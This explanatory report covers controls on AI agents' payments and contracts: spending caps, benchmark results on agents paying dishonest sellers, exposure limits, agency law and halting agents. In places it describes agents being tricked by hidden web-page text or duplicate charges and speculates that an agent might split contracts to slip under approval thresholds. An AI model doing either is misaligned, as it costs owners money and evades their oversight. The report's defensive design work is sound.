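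A spending cap is outside the agent's control only if the agent can't reach the signing code without going through the cap. Wang's browser design runs the checks and the signing in a separate process. That process reads the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, because the agent's description could be false, and stores the spending totals where the agent can't change them.

Wang's target is to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or querying at most 5% of legitimate ones. If 10 payments in 1,000 were unauthorised, a wallet that only just met this target would block nine of them and interrupt about 50 legitimate payments. An owner who gets that many queries may start approving them without reading, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings.

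| Permission | Who enforces the limit | Is it outside the agent? | Does it cover the items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | The credential provider and the seller | Yes, although the ban on reuse may depend on the agent's software | Yes, but only the seller checks them |
| Card token | The card network or issuer | Yes | No |
| Capped wallet | The code that controls the key | Only if the agent can't reach the key another way | No |

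### APEX: caps on the payment server

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) puts the spending cap on the server that takes the payment. When an agent requests data, the server replies with a price. Before accepting a payment, the server checks that it is no more than $10 and that the day's total will not pass $100. Once the agent has paid, the server issues a signed token that works once and expires after five minutes. The payments were simulated and modelled on UPI, India's instant payment system.

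The tests covered six scenarios, each with requests that cost $10. The table shows spending in one trial of each.

| Scenario | Requests | Spending without caps | Spending with caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 |
| Reused tokens | 10 | $100 | $100 |
| Forged tokens | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Tokens used before they expire | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment requests | 5 | $50 | $50 |
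| Total | 65 | $550 | $400 |

In the tests, the server enforced its caps and cut spending by 27%. But $100 of the $150 saved came from normal use, in which nothing had gone wrong and the agent needed more than its daily budget. The tests don't show that the caps separate good purchases from bad ones.

Uddin and colleagues report a success rate of 52.8% with the caps on, but this average includes two attacks that were supposed to fail. Without the attacks, 60 of 90 requests succeeded. The server blocked all 20 reused tokens and all 20 forged ones whether or not the caps were on, so the tokens, not the caps, provided this protection. No test used an expired token, so the five-minute limit is untested.

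APEX also protects against accidental repeat payments. The agent attaches an identifier to each payment, and if it sends the same payment again with the same identifier, the server returns the earlier token without charging again. This worked in all ten attempts. It would have limited the workshop's tyre loop to one payment, as long as each repeat kept the original identifier.

In the test system, each payment request includes a setting for whether the caps apply, so an agent could turn them off. This makes it easy to compare the versions, but a server in real use would have to control the setting itself. The daily cap also applies to each server separately, so an agent that bought from ten such sellers could spend $1,000 a day.

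### The Agent Money Benchmark

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well agents spend a client's money by having 12 AI models use real money to buy data from simulated sellers. The models paid in USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar, on the Solana blockchain.

Each model attempted 80 payment tasks, such as calculating the combined market value of two companies from share prices and company filings that it had to buy. The client set a budget and asked for an expense report. Some sellers were dishonest and, for example, quoted more than their listed price or asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Ordinary code checked the answer, the payments and the expense report.

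| Type of task | Runs | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation and accounting | 324 | 276 | 85.2% |
| Buying data within a tight budget | 324 | 304 | 93.8% |
| Dealing with dishonest sellers | 312 | 205 | 65.7% |

The models were much better at keeping to a budget than at refusing a bad charge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment, the models paid it in 52 of 108 cases. They accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 cases.

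In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, two models had each made 12 purchases at 0.1 cents apiece when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet 5.5 paid, spent 1.3 cents in total and failed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for 1 cent and passed, having spent 2.2 cents in total.

Both models stayed within budget, and the one that failed had spent less. The benchmark scored the decision rather than the amount spent, which is reasonable because an agent that pays whenever a seller asks again could lose far more on larger purchases. Sonnet paid all nine times a seller asked again, while Opus never paid in such cases.

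Five models made no payment or budget errors: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Of these, Fable 5.2, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 tasks. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 36.

### Research questions and wasted money

The benchmark also had 76 research questions that required live data. One was to find a cryptocurrency investment pool that met certain requirements and explain its high yield. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches, using the full budget of three cents. Sol scored 100 out of 100, while Luna scored zero after wrongly reporting that no such pool existed. Their receipts alone would not have shown which client got a useful answer.

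Chen and colleagues combine the two parts into an estimate of waste, with half the spending assigned to each:

waste per $100 = 50 × share wasted on payment tasks + 50 × share wasted on research

A failed payment task counts as entirely wasted, and a research answer that scores 80 out of 100 counts as 20% wasted. Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% on payment tasks and 39.2% on research:

50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392 ≈ $21

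This was the lowest of the 12, and Luna's $70.80 was the highest. These figures include the cost of running the models, which was usually much larger than the cost of the data bought from sellers. Sonnet's payment tasks cost about 44 cents each on average, so one duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent could waste the 44 cents spent on a task.

### How far the benchmark applies to ordinary shopping

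The tasks described here had budgets of a few cents, while Meta said that purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Models might be more careful with larger sums, but dishonest sellers would also try harder.

Each model attempted each task only once. A model that makes no errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7%. The simulated sellers also shared one receiving wallet, so the tasks couldn't test whether an agent would notice a wrong payment address.

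Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which built the benchmark and runs the gateway that connected the models. The company may gain if customers worry about how agents spend money, though the authors have published their results and examples for others to check.

### Three checks that a budget leaves out

Chen and colleagues recommend checking prices and receipts before an agent pays. The benchmark includes lookalike sellers, which is a good reason to check the payee too.

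| Check before paying | What it catches | Failed runs with this main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the quote with the listed price | Overcharging | 55 |
| Look for an earlier receipt for the same item | Paying twice | 55 |
| Compare the payee with an approved list | Lookalike or unapproved sellers | At most 10 |

The models failed 175 of the 960 payment runs. The price and receipt checks could have raised the pass rate from 82% to at most 93%, by preventing all 110 failures in their two rows. The gain might have been smaller, since some of those runs might have failed for another reason. No payment check would have corrected the 25 runs that failed mainly because of a wrong final answer.

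Ordinary code can run all three checks outside the agent, but each can cause false declines. A receipt check can safely block a second payment for the same data file, but the bicycle workshop has good reason to buy the same brake cable every month. For such repeat purchases, the check could compare order numbers, or ask the owner when a repeat comes unusually soon. APEX's identifiers wouldn't catch a seller who asks for a second payment, because the server would treat that payment as a new purchase.

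AP2 can limit which payees an agent uses, but it has no limit that compares a price with the listed price. Suppose the user's mandate allows a resale site as well as the box office. The box office lists the two tickets at $400 in total, and the agent pays the resale site $950. The purchase passes every check, and the user overpays by $550. AP2 allows developers to add new kinds of limit, so a developer could add one that requires the price to be no more than 10% above the box office's. Sellers and credential providers that don't yet support the new limit would have to reject any mandate that contains it.

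### Who pays for the wrong tickets

AP2's introduction lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable for an incorrect purchase. The specification defines the evidence for a dispute, but it doesn't establish who is accountable and leaves the handling of disputes to others.

If the agent pays $1,100 under a $1,000 mandate, the signed records show that somebody approved a payment they should have refused. The user has a strong case, although card rules and contracts decide which company has to pay. If the seller signs a basket of tickets but sends different ones, the signed basket is good evidence against the seller.

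A purchase within the mandate is harder to dispute. The user who paid $950 had agreed to spend up to $1,000 on those tickets from that resale site, and the site delivered them. The user would probably bear the loss unless the site accepts returns, consumer law gives a right to cancel or the agent's developer has promised compensation. A mandate could weaken the user's position, because it proves that the user accepted the limits. In the US, it was already unclear whether such payments count as authorised.

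It is even less clear who should pay if hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into a bad purchase, because the user and the seller may both have acted honestly and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, and it relies on the mandate to limit the damage.

The payment method also affects the chance of getting money back. A bank can reverse a disputed card payment, but a completed blockchain transfer stays in place unless the recipient agrees to return the money.

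The user's most dependable protection is therefore a tight mandate. For tickets listed at $400, a maximum of $450 would limit any overpayment to $50. But if booking fees brought the price to $460, the agent could not buy the tickets.

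## Limiting what a general-purpose agent can commit its owner to

A payment cap limits the money that leaves an account, but a general-purpose agent can also sign contracts, start subscriptions, place orders and promise work. Each of these commits the owner to pay or perform later, and the obligation may last long after the agent has stopped. A limit has to count each commitment when the agent makes it, because blocking the payment later doesn't cancel the debt.

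### A $5,000 cap and a $10,800 contract

Suppose the bicycle workshop replaces its purchasing program with a general-purpose agent and caps the agent's payments at $5,000 a month. The agent signs a 12-month contract for booking software at $900 a month, with no right to cancel. The payment record shows $900, but the contract commits the workshop to paying 12 × $900 = $10,800.

The agent could sign five such contracts in the first month, paying only $4,500 but committing the workshop to $54,000. The payment cap allows $60,000 of spending over a year anyway, but without contracts, an owner who noticed a problem in the first week could stop the later payments. Once the contracts are signed, stopping the payments would breach them. A contract whose first payment is due next month adds nothing to this month's total, so the cap doesn't limit how many of those the agent could sign.

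A cap on commitments needs a different total:

exposure = money spent + the largest amount still owed on every open commitment

| Commitment | Paid this month | Most still owed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts already delivered | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Booking software, 12 months at $900 | $900 | $9,900 | $10,800 |
| Phone line at $50, one month's notice | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Tyres on order, payable on delivery | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
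| Stand at a bicycle fair | $300 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Total | $1,850 | $13,550 | $15,400 |

With an exposure cap of $20,000, the agent has $4,600 left, so it can't sign another 12-month contract at $500 a month, which would commit $6,000. The amount spent resets to zero each month, but the $13,550 still owed carries over. Knight's position limits were flawed in this respect because they didn't count outstanding orders.

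The phone line counts for only $100 if somebody gives notice to cancel it. Otherwise it keeps renewing, so the lower figure is safe to use only if a program sends the notice automatically when the workshop reaches its cap.

The total should also include promises of work. If the agent promises a courier company 500 repairs at $10 each and each repair costs the workshop $60, the workshop loses $25,000, even though its payment record shows $5,000 of income.

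### Who works out the largest amount

An agent that misreads a contract will also misreport what it could cost, so the cost has to come from a source other than the agent. In the cryptocurrency wallet that Wang describes, both sides of a deal between agents sign a form with nine fields, including the item, the price and the delivery deadline. Before the owner's side signs, the wallet's own code reads the price from the form and checks it against the owner's limits as if it were a payment.

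Wang's budgets include outstanding reservations, but each covers a single day, week or calendar month. A $10,800 commitment would therefore take $10,800 from this month's budget and nothing from next month's, even though most of it might still be unpaid. Under an exposure cap, the commitment would count until the last payment.

Ordinary code can read a price field but can't reliably find a renewal clause in a supplier's long contract. The workshop could let the agent sign only standard forms that state a maximum amount, and send everything else to a person. That would block many good deals at first, but a person would need to review each supplier's standard terms only once.

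### Promises without a maximum

Some promises have no upper limit on what the owner might have to pay. An indemnity, for example, is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the agent rents the stand at the bicycle fair for $1,500 and agrees to indemnify the organiser against injury claims, a falling bicycle could cost the workshop $2 million.

An uncapped indemnity could exceed any exposure limit, so an agent with a limit has to refuse it unless the other side agrees to a maximum, such as $10,000. Insurance helps, but a $1 million policy won't cover losses above that amount and may exclude mistakes by software. If the workshop is a limited company, its owners could lose the business but usually not their homes or other personal assets, unless they have given personal guarantees.

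A strict ban on indemnities would make the agent decline many agreements its owner would accept, because ordinary online terms of service often contain an indemnity. A reasonable compromise is to have a person approve the terms of the few dozen services the workshop uses and to block indemnities everywhere else.

### When a contract binds the owner despite the limit

With human agents, a private limit often doesn't protect the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. US law distinguishes actual authority, which depends on what the principal told the agent, from apparent authority. Under the rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct.

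Suppose the workshop appoints a purchasing manager and privately forbids contracts above $5,000. The manager signs the $10,800 software contract. The supplier saw the job title, knew nothing of the limit and had no reason to suspect one, so the contract probably binds the workshop. The workshop may have a claim against the manager.

Scholars disagree about whether the doctrine of apparent authority applies to AI agents. Deborah DeMott, who was the reporter for the *Restatement*, argues that an AI agent is a tool and not a legal agent, because agency is a relationship between two persons, but that apparent authority could still help decide who is liable. Mik (2026) reviews DeMott's article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and doubts that the doctrine is needed, because the user of a tool is responsible anyway and a customer may not think of a company's bot as separate from the company.

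The owner gains little from winning this argument. If the agent is a tool, the owner has in effect signed the contract, and a private setting in the tool matters no more to the supplier than a private note. If the software is treated as a legal agent, the workshop might be unable to plead that nobody there had read the renewal clause, because the law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows.

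US statutes on electronic contracts also give the owner little help. Under *West Virginia Code §39A-1-14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The wording comes from a uniform law that 49 states have adopted, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. A federal statute, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act*, likewise prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because it is electronic.

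### The UNCITRAL model law and the Air Canada chatbot

The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed another procedure (UNCITRAL, 2025). A party can't avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. The article leaves the question of who is liable to other law.

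Article 8, which countries may leave out, lets the owner escape some contracts. The other party can't rely on an action by the agent if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the owner didn't expect it.

If the agent usually orders ten brake cables at a time and one day orders 10,000, a regular supplier should probably realise that something is wrong, so the workshop has a good case for escaping the order. The $10,800 software contract is harder to escape, because the supplier sells the same contract to many small shops. The condition about the owner's expectations may also become harder to meet, because an owner who has read about agents exceeding their limits will find it harder to claim that this was unforeseeable.

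*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, is often cited as showing that companies must stand by what their software tells customers. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline didn't allow applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

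The ruling concerns negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot had apparent authority or had formed a contract, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. But the airline's defence is relevant to spending limits. The airline argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot's answer linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

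PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent policies.

### Telling the other side about a limit

A limit protects the owner better if the other party knows about it. According to guidance for New York juries from the New York State Bar Association (2020), anyone who deals with an agent must make reasonable efforts to find out the actual scope of its authority. A supplier who has read that the workshop's agent can't sign contracts over $2,000 can't reasonably believe it may sign one for $10,800. Under Article 8, the same notice would help show that the supplier knew the owner didn't expect the contract.

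The Air Canada ruling suggests that the notice should be in the agent's messages and on the order, since a supplier may never open a separate web page. The supplier must also be able to apply the limit. It can check a contract against a $2,000 maximum, but it can't know whether the agent has already spent $4,800 of a $5,000 monthly cap with other firms. So the workshop should publish its per-contract limit and enforce the monthly cap itself.

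If the workshop publishes a maximum price, a seller who knows that the agent can pay $2,000 may not offer $1,400. The workshop can reduce this problem by publishing one general limit well above the price of most of its purchases, or by publishing limits on the length and type of contract.

If both sides sign the limit, they can also agree in advance what happens when an agent exceeds it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of May 2026. The parties write the agents' permitted parameters into a framework contract. Under one option, an action outside those parameters doesn't bind the agent's user. Under another, the user avoids being bound only if it promptly tells the other side.

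The draft also requires each firm to set its software to match the agreed parameters. If the workshop agrees to a $2,000 limit and forgets to enter it, the workshop has broken the agreement. These terms suit firms that trade regularly, since few firms would negotiate a framework contract to buy one phone line. They also suit firms that share an online marketplace, whose operator could put the terms in its rules.

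A signed mandate could serve a similar purpose for a single purchase, since it shows the seller what the user allowed. But Klungness and colleagues point out that courts haven't tested this kind of record.

### What happens just below an approval threshold

Many organisations let staff make small purchases freely but require approval or competitive bids above a threshold. Owners could apply the same rule to agents, although human staff often keep contracts just below the threshold.

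Economists detect this by looking for bunching. Suppose about 100 contracts would fall in each $5,000 band around $100,000 without a threshold. After a new rule requires competitive bids above $100,000, 150 contracts fall in the band just below it and 60 in the band just above. The surplus below and the shortfall above suggest that buyers have changed contract values.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below new thresholds. They compared contract values before and after the reform, which rules out pre-existing patterns (described in an earlier version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*). Contracts bunched just below the thresholds for construction and services, and to a lesser degree for goods. Manipulated contracts were three times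 as likely to go to firms whose owners can stay anonymous.

Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, used a change in a US federal threshold and also found substantial bunching. The extra rules above the threshold discouraged some purchases altogether, and contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards. Italian public works contracts that officials kept below a threshold attracted fewer bidders but had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. Some buyers may therefore avoid a threshold because the approval process is slow or unhelpful.

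Buyers can stay below a threshold by trimming a price slightly or dividing one contract into several. When one reform lowered a threshold for competitive awards, buyers mainly avoided it by dividing contracts, and favouritism explained this better than efficiency did.

These studies concern officials, so they can't show how often an AI agent would split a contract. An agent has no relatives to favor, but if it is trained to finish tasks and approval takes a day, splitting a purchase is an obvious way to finish sooner. A supplier eager for the sale might also suggest it.

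### Totals by supplier and purpose

Suppose the workshop requires approval for any commitment above $2,000. The agent could replace the $10,800 software contract with six two-month contracts at $1,800 each. A $2,000 cap on total commitments to each supplier would stop the second contract.

The agent could then use six suppliers, so the workshop also needs a limit on total spending for each purpose, such as $2,000 for software. The agent shouldn't assign the purposes, because it could record one contract as software, another as marketing and a third as training. Ordinary code could assign them from a list of suppliers that a person maintains.

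A limit on total spending per supplier can fail when ownership is hidden, because six firms with different names may belong to the same person. The Czech result suggests that this is a realistic concern where contracts sit just below a threshold. The workshop could require its owner to approve the first contract with any new supplier, so that the owner would at least look at all six firms.

The totals have to allow for normal purchasing. If the workshop usually buys $3,000 of parts a month from one distributor, a $2,000 total would send routine orders to the owner every month. A total of $4,500 for that distributor would avoid most of these false declines and still stop a large order split into smaller ones.

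### Authority that grows with a good record

An owner might start an agent with a small limit and raise it as the agent proves reliable. Wang reports that Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed tiered permissions that widen as trust grows. Wang's own design has four levels: making payments, negotiating, making commitments, and full authority. The owner has to confirm each increase, even if the agent has a good record.

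An owner can calculate how long an agent's record has to be. If the agent completes n deals without an error, its true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Suppose the owner accepts an average loss of at most $10 a deal, and an error loses the deal's whole value.

| Deals without an error | Highest likely error rate | Largest deal to allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $333 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,000 |
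| 3,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 |

By this rule, the agent needs 3,240 clean deals before it may sign the $10,800 contract. At eight deals a day, that takes 405 days, and the model's supplier may well have replaced the model by then. A developer could reach a large number of deals sooner by pooling the records of many owners.

The calculation also assumes that large deals are like small ones. Buying 3,000 brake cables correctly is little evidence that an agent can read an indemnity clause. A dishonest supplier could treat the agent fairly on small orders until its limit rises, then cheat it on a large one. The faults in a 12-month contract may not appear until the ninth month, so a record of recent contracts looks better than it should.

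The owner should keep separate records for payments, subscriptions and long contracts, and count a contract as successful only once it has ended. European card rules already tie larger exemptions to a fraud rate, but that rate is measured across a very large number of similar payments.

### Approvals and cooling-off periods

Requiring approval for large commitments doesn't require a long record, but it depends on the owner's attention. In Wang's design, a request to the owner expires after 30 minutes by default and the agent then can't sign, so the workshop may lose a good deal overnight. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, until the owner approves them without reading. The design doesn't yet limit the number of requests.

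Overlapping permissions can weaken a threshold too. Wang's wallet approves an action if any one of the owner's policies allows it. Suppose the workshop sets limits of $500 for daily purchases and $5,000 for emergencies. A $3,000 purchase will go through if it meets the emergency policy's other conditions, even when there is no emergency.

A cooling-off period gives the owner more time. The workshop could hold every contract above $2,000 for 24 hours and sign it automatically unless somebody objects. Suppose one contract in 100 is bad, each is worth $10,800, and the owner catches 80% of the bad ones during the delay:

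0.01 × 0.8 × $10,800 = $86.40

The delay is worthwhile if it costs less than about $86 per contract on average, which is likely for booking software but not for concert tickets. It has no benefit if nobody looks at the contracts while they wait.

A right to cancel after signing would let the agent act at once. Consumers have this right for many online purchases in Europe, but businesses generally have to negotiate it with the other party. A supplier will probably charge for keeping goods available for a buyer who may cancel. Until the right expires, the ledger should count the full price unless a program can cancel without the agent's help.

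### Halting a market of agents

Limits on each agent don't cap what many agents do together. Suppose 100 bicycle workshops use the same model, each with an exposure cap of $20,000. A false report of a tyre shortage leads them all to order as much as they can. One distributor receives $2 million of orders, although no workshop has exceeded its limit. The distributor's own agent may then order heavily from factories.

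*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) classifies agent markets by how separate they are from the human economy. If agents trade only credits that nobody can exchange for money, an operator can halt the market with little harm outside it. The tyre market isn't separate at all, because real factories and delivery firms act on the orders.

A marketplace could use a circuit breaker that compares the total value of new commitments in the past hour with the usual value for that hour. If the total reached five times the usual value, the marketplace would stop new contracts for 15 minutes and ask for confirmation of recent ones. A breaker is easier to design for share markets because a broad index measures the whole market, while tyres, software and repairs have no common price. Total value is a cruder measure than an index, and a real shortage would also trip the breaker.

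Agents may also order early if they expect a halt (the magnet effect), or move to a marketplace that is still open. Halting several marketplaces together would prevent the move but would require their operators to agree on a threshold and share data. Klungness and colleagues write that, in the US, a platform able to pause or redirect payments under its own risk rules may face closer regulation, including a requirement for state money transmission licences. A halt that only stops new contracts, without pausing or redirecting payments, would probably carry less of this risk.

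The halt should also let agents carry out existing contracts. Stopping a delivery of food or medicine can do harm within hours, whereas an owner who can't trade a share still holds it.

### Winding down a halted agent

When an owner freezes an agent in Wang's system, the wallet stops signing for it and rejects its pending requests. The freeze doesn't recall signed transactions, money already in escrow (held by a third party until delivery) or spending allowances the agent has granted. The owner has to revoke those separately. A freeze can also leave a bad contract running, because the frozen agent can't sign a cancellation.

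Exposure can grow during a halt. If the agent has offered to buy $3,000 of frames and the seller accepts an hour after the halt begins, the workshop may have a new contract. Whoever halts the agent should therefore withdraw its open offers at once and review its subscriptions before they renew.

For a half-finished deal, as for an interrupted task, only future costs and benefits matter. Continuing is better when:

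value of finishing − amount still to pay > −(cost of cancelling)

The workshop has paid a $300 deposit for its stand at the bicycle fair and owes another $1,200. Suppose attending is worth $900 and cancelling costs $500. Going would lose the workshop another $300 and cancelling would lose it another $500, so it should go, although it should never have booked the stand. If cancelling cost only $200, it should cancel.

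Some commitments depend on each other. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes projects in which the quality of the whole is the product of the quality of its parts. If the workshop keeps the stand but cancels the van that carries its bicycles, the stand is worth almost nothing, so the owner has to decide about both together.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest getting more from a fixed budget by having an AI estimate how much each part of a project would gain from extra money, then using an ordinary algorithm to divide the budget. In their tests, this preserved more of the project's quality than letting a model divide the money directly, especially when the budget was tight. An owner could similarly set aside enough for every essential part before the agent signs the first contract.

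A faulty agent shouldn't decide which of its deals to finish, because the fault may affect its estimates. The workshop could give that job to a separate program that works from the ledger of commitments. The program could withdraw offers, send cancellation notices and pay approved bills, but not make new deals. Its payments should be exempt from the $5,000 monthly cap, since they already counted toward the exposure cap at signing and blocking them would add late fees.

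Someone would still have to review the agent's most recent contracts on the day of the halt. Under the draft terms that require prompt notice, the workshop could lose its right to reject an unauthorised contract if it waited for the engineers to find the fault.
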